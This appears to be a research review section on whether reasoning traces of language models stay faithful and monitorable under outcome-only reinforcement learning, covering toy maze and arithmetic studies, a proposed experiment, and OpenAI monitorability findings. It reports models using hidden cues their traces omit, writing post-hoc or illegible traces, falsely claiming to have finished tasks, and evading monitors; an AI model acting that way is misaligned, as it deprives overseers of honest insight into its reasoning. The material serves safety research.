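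A judge checks the traces that led to right answers and flags 20% of them before training and 34% afterwards. In a trial with inserted mistakes, it caught 83% of the faulty traces and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean ones. Correcting for these error rates gives about 13% before training and 32% afterwards. Most of the new errors are in the second source, where the model alters its arithmetic to reach the problem number.

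The model also learned the shortcut with one of the two other seeds, but not with the other. The confidence intervals don't cover this variation between seeds, because they reflect only how precisely the researcher measured one trained model.

### Matching results to failures

A run can match more than one row of this table, as the invented one does.

| Failure | Pattern of results | What else could cause it | Next check |
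|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | Low CIR, high TRACE, few inserted errors reach the answer, and direct answering works as well | Guessing, long checks after an honest solution, or better error correction | Probability of the answer before the trace, and results on harder questions |
| Concealment | The answer follows a cue that the trace omits, whether CIR is high or low | Random changes of answer, or a classifier that misses indirect mentions | More uncued samples and a second classifier |
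| Illegible trace | More language switches, repetition or unfinished responses, often with low SR | A low token limit, compact notation or a weak verifier | Delete or translate the unclear passages and have the model answer again |
| False steps with a right answer | A tested judge finds errors, even if SR and CIR are high | The judge's own mistakes, or trivial slips | Read a sample by hand, then correct the false steps and see whether the answer changes |

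## What can small training runs show that synthetic toy models and large models cannot?

An audit can show that a model's answer doesn't depend on its trace, but it can rarely show what the network computed instead. Some researchers therefore study synthetic toy models, tiny networks they train from scratch on generated problems so that a program can check every written step. These networks lack the behaviors that a language model learns in pretraining. Large models have those behaviors, but their training runs cost too much to repeat with one setting changed. Small pretrained models also have them and are cheap enough to retrain many times.

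### Mazes with checkable traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained networks with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of how the search algorithm A* had explored it, and a path to the goal. A* lists the cells it has reached and repeatedly explores the most promising one. Its rules are exact, so a program could replay each network's trace and find the first step that broke a rule.

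The researchers then trained the networks further with GRPO. For some networks, part of the original training data had paired mazes with traces from other mazes. The table shows each network's results on the kind of maze it was trained on.

| Training data before GRPO | Right answers, before and after GRPO | Valid traces among right answers, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly placed walls, correct traces | 56% → 89% | 81% → 43% |
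| No loops, correct traces | 80% → 90% | 97% → 98% |
| No loops, a quarter of traces swapped | 65% → 83% | 85% → 92% |
| No loops, half swapped | 62% → 88% | 81% → 74% |
| No loops, three-quarters swapped | 60% → 91% | 30% → 13% |

In the first row, the share of responses with a right answer and a valid trace fell from 46% to 39%, while the share with a right answer and an invalid trace rose from 11% to 50%. The whole gain in accuracy therefore came from responses with invalid traces. The loop-free mazes suggest that the starting model matters, since GRPO made valid traces more common only where most traces were already correct. Rewarding only right answers would produce this pattern if invalid traces led to right answers more often than valid ones in the other networks.

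An invalid trace could still be useful. In the network from the first row, the share of traces whose first error was exploring an unlisted cell rose from 18% to 40%. A trace with this error breaks the rules of A* but may still record a search that the network uses. Valmeekam and colleagues didn't alter the traces to see whether the answers changed. They also report only one GRPO run for each network.

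A pretrained model may not need traces even when a toy model does. A network trained from scratch on loop-free mazes and their solutions, without traces, solved only 10% of the test mazes. Qwen3-8B solved 99.7% after similar training on a tenth as many examples, perhaps because its pretraining had included mazes.

### Arithmetic with a step to ignore

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) tested directly whether a network used its written step. They trained three-layer networks on calculations such as 2 × 9 − 19, followed by the step 18 − 19 and the answer. The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so the answer, −1, becomes 96. They corrupted some of the questions and steps in the training data but kept the original answers. They later replaced the intermediate result with a random number and checked whether the network's answer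 changed.

When few of the written steps in the training data contained errors, the networks used the step, probably because it left only one operation to perform. They could have learned to calculate the answer from the question instead. Above a certain error rate, they learned to ignore the step. In one run, with errors in 1% of questions and 10% of steps, the network first relied on the step and reached about 90% accuracy, then later calculated the answer from the question and reached about 99%. A five-layer network made this change much sooner.

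The researchers also tested a shortcut, using questions that ended in multiplication by 0, 2 or 19 in arithmetic that wraps around at 38, where the answer is often 0. Changing the written step affected these answers less, and they concluded that shortcuts make reasoning less faithful. But anything multiplied by 0 is 0. Even a network that used the step perfectly would keep the same answer in about 52% of these tests, compared with 8% for questions in general. The comparison therefore exaggerates the effect of the shortcut.

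These toy models leave out much of what makes small language models difficult to study. Their traces contain only coordinates or numbers, so the models have no pretrained habit of giving plausible explanations. Wang and colleagues trained their networks to predict the written steps as well as the answers, whereas an outcome-only reward depends only on the answer. The mazes included no hint that would have made the trace unnecessary. A single training run on a small pretrained model can combine this habit with an outcome-only reward and a hint, but nobody knows the model's true computation.

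### A design that combines the two

A combined experiment needs generated puzzles that differ in whether a model must write out the steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used abstract puzzles that would suit it. One is equivalent to turning a pointer on a dial with 60 positions. The order of the turns doesn't matter, so a network can add them up in a single pass. Another is equivalent to rearranging five cups using moves that each amount to an even number of swaps. The order of the moves matters, and there are 60 possible final arrangements, so a random guess is right one time in 60 on either puzzle.

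He and colleagues trained four-layer networks to write a trace giving the result after every move. On the puzzle equivalent to the cups, the networks were always right, even with 128 moves, but fell to chance when filler replaced the trace. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer didn't remove their dependence on the trace. With 32 moves, the networks trained this way were right 71–80% of the time with their traces and less than 2% of the time without them. Outcome-only training therefore didn't lead them to a direct method, although other four-layer networks had learned to track about 30 moves in a single pass, but only when trained on the result after every move.

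A small language model has many more layers, so it could in theory track a long list of moves without writing anything, but in practice it may fail even on the dial. Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had no training on these puzzles, scored at most 3% on every version when they answered without a trace. The experiment should therefore include runs that train the model to answer directly, and use list lengths at which those runs succeed on the dial but stay near chance on the cups.

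The lists should vary in length so that the model succeeds at least sometimes. When Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on arithmetic problems of up to 10 steps, it solved 91.6% of 15-step problems, far more than after training on 15-step problems alone. Training on only very easy problems also failed.

Each prompt would contain a code, which would identify the right answer in half of the runs and be random in the rest. Half of the runs would start from an ordinary instruction-tuned model with about 3 billion parameters, and half from a copy trained to admit using such codes. The KL coefficient would be either 0 or 0.02, with the starting model as the reference. With three seeds for each combination, there would be 48 runs, plus six direct-answer runs. All of them would cost about $1,600 at TinyZero's cost per run.

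To test whether a trained model uses its trace, researchers would change one result in the trace and let the model continue. They can calculate where the remaining moves lead from the altered result, so they know which wrong answer a model that uses its trace should give. Checking for that answer is more informative than checking only whether the answer changes, because a confused model might also change its answer. Prompts with a wrong code would show whether the model follows the code instead.

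| Puzzle | Code | Starting model | KL penalty | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial | Random | Either | Either | Altered steps affect the answer less as training continues |
| Cups | Random | Either | Either | Answers keep following altered steps |
| Either | Gives the answer | Ordinary | None | Answers follow the code, and traces rarely mention it |
| Either | Gives the answer | Ordinary | 0.02 | The same, with even fewer mentions |
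| Either | Gives the answer | Admits using codes | None | Answers follow the code, and mentions become more common |
| Either | Gives the answer | Admits using codes | 0.02 | Answers follow the code, and mentions remain common |

The model should start relying on the code sooner on the cups puzzle, where solving the puzzle honestly earns less reward at first. The last row tests one explanation of the UK AI Security Institute's result, that the penalty hides a shortcut only because the reference model rarely writes about it. If that is right, the penalty should not hide the code when the reference model writes about it often. If the penalty hid the code in runs from both starting models, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete. If answers to the cups puzzle stopped changing to match altered steps when the code was random, outcome-only training would have made traces post-hoc even on a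 task where direct training fails.

### Do the findings hold for large models?

OpenAI has published measurements from two much larger reinforcement learning runs, for early versions of its reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues used 13 evaluations, including tests with hints, impossible programming tasks and opportunities for sabotage. They used the same kind of monitorability score as Xiong and colleagues did for small models.

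Average monitorability rose early in the training of both o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, then stayed roughly level, except for a considerable dip midway through GPT-5.1 Codex Max's training. The early rise matches Xiong and colleagues' results for models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. During o3's training, however, monitorability fell on two sets of multiple-choice questions with added hints, probably because the traces for those questions became shorter. Jia and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model likewise mentioned hints less as it trained on mathematics.

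Large models can also hide something simple more easily than something that takes work. In tests where a model could misbehave, Guan and colleagues found clear cases of undetectable misbehaviour only when the model's tools had failed or information was missing. The model could then just claim to have finished the task, which takes no reasoning. Most of the cues that small models omit from their traces are just as easy to use.

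The findings on model size are harder to reconcile. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a series of models that OpenAI trained with a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, followed by reinforcement learning on the same problems. At equal capability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. Using the smaller model requires more computation and may slightly reduce capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

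In Yu and colleagues' puzzles, by contrast, the smallest model most often had uninformative traces. Both results could be true, because a larger model can write more useful steps but also needs them less. The available evidence doesn't show at what size traces stop improving. When He and colleagues replaced the traces of four models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with filler on MATH500 problems, each model's accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The largest model solved the most problems without its trace, but it needed the trace on about as many problems as the others did.

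*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) compared 14 models and found that, among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible traces. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final responses. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more legible traces. Traces also became less legible on harder questions, much as language mixing increased with the difficulty of logic puzzles.

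Cutting the traces off at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggests that the illegible text helped. But the cut also removes everything after that point. Cutting equally long sections from legible traces would show how much of the loss came from removing illegible text in particular.

Other small-model findings, including the UK AI Security Institute's result on KL penalties, have no clear counterpart in these studies. Yu and colleagues compared CIR before and after training and trained matching models to answer directly, whereas OpenAI measured only what a monitor could detect. The small models that copied "reasoning process here" into their traces were not rewarded for hiding their reasoning, whereas Guan and colleagues saw traces shrink to filler words such as "Weasel" only after rewarding a model for making its actions hard to predict from its trace.

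OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a substantial decrease in monitorability, which weakens the reassuring trend in OpenAI's data from earlier models. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra scored significantly lower than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter responses alone can't explain the decline. OpenAI cautions that its evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to.

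Reinforcement learning may not be the cause. The news site Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning that the network runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes each token, so it can do more computation without writing anything down. Small training runs could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could train matched models with and without recurrent depth, using the same outcome-only reward, and measure monitorability before and after reinforcement learning. If the recurrent model scored lower from the start and both then changed by similar amounts, the architecture would be the more likely cause.
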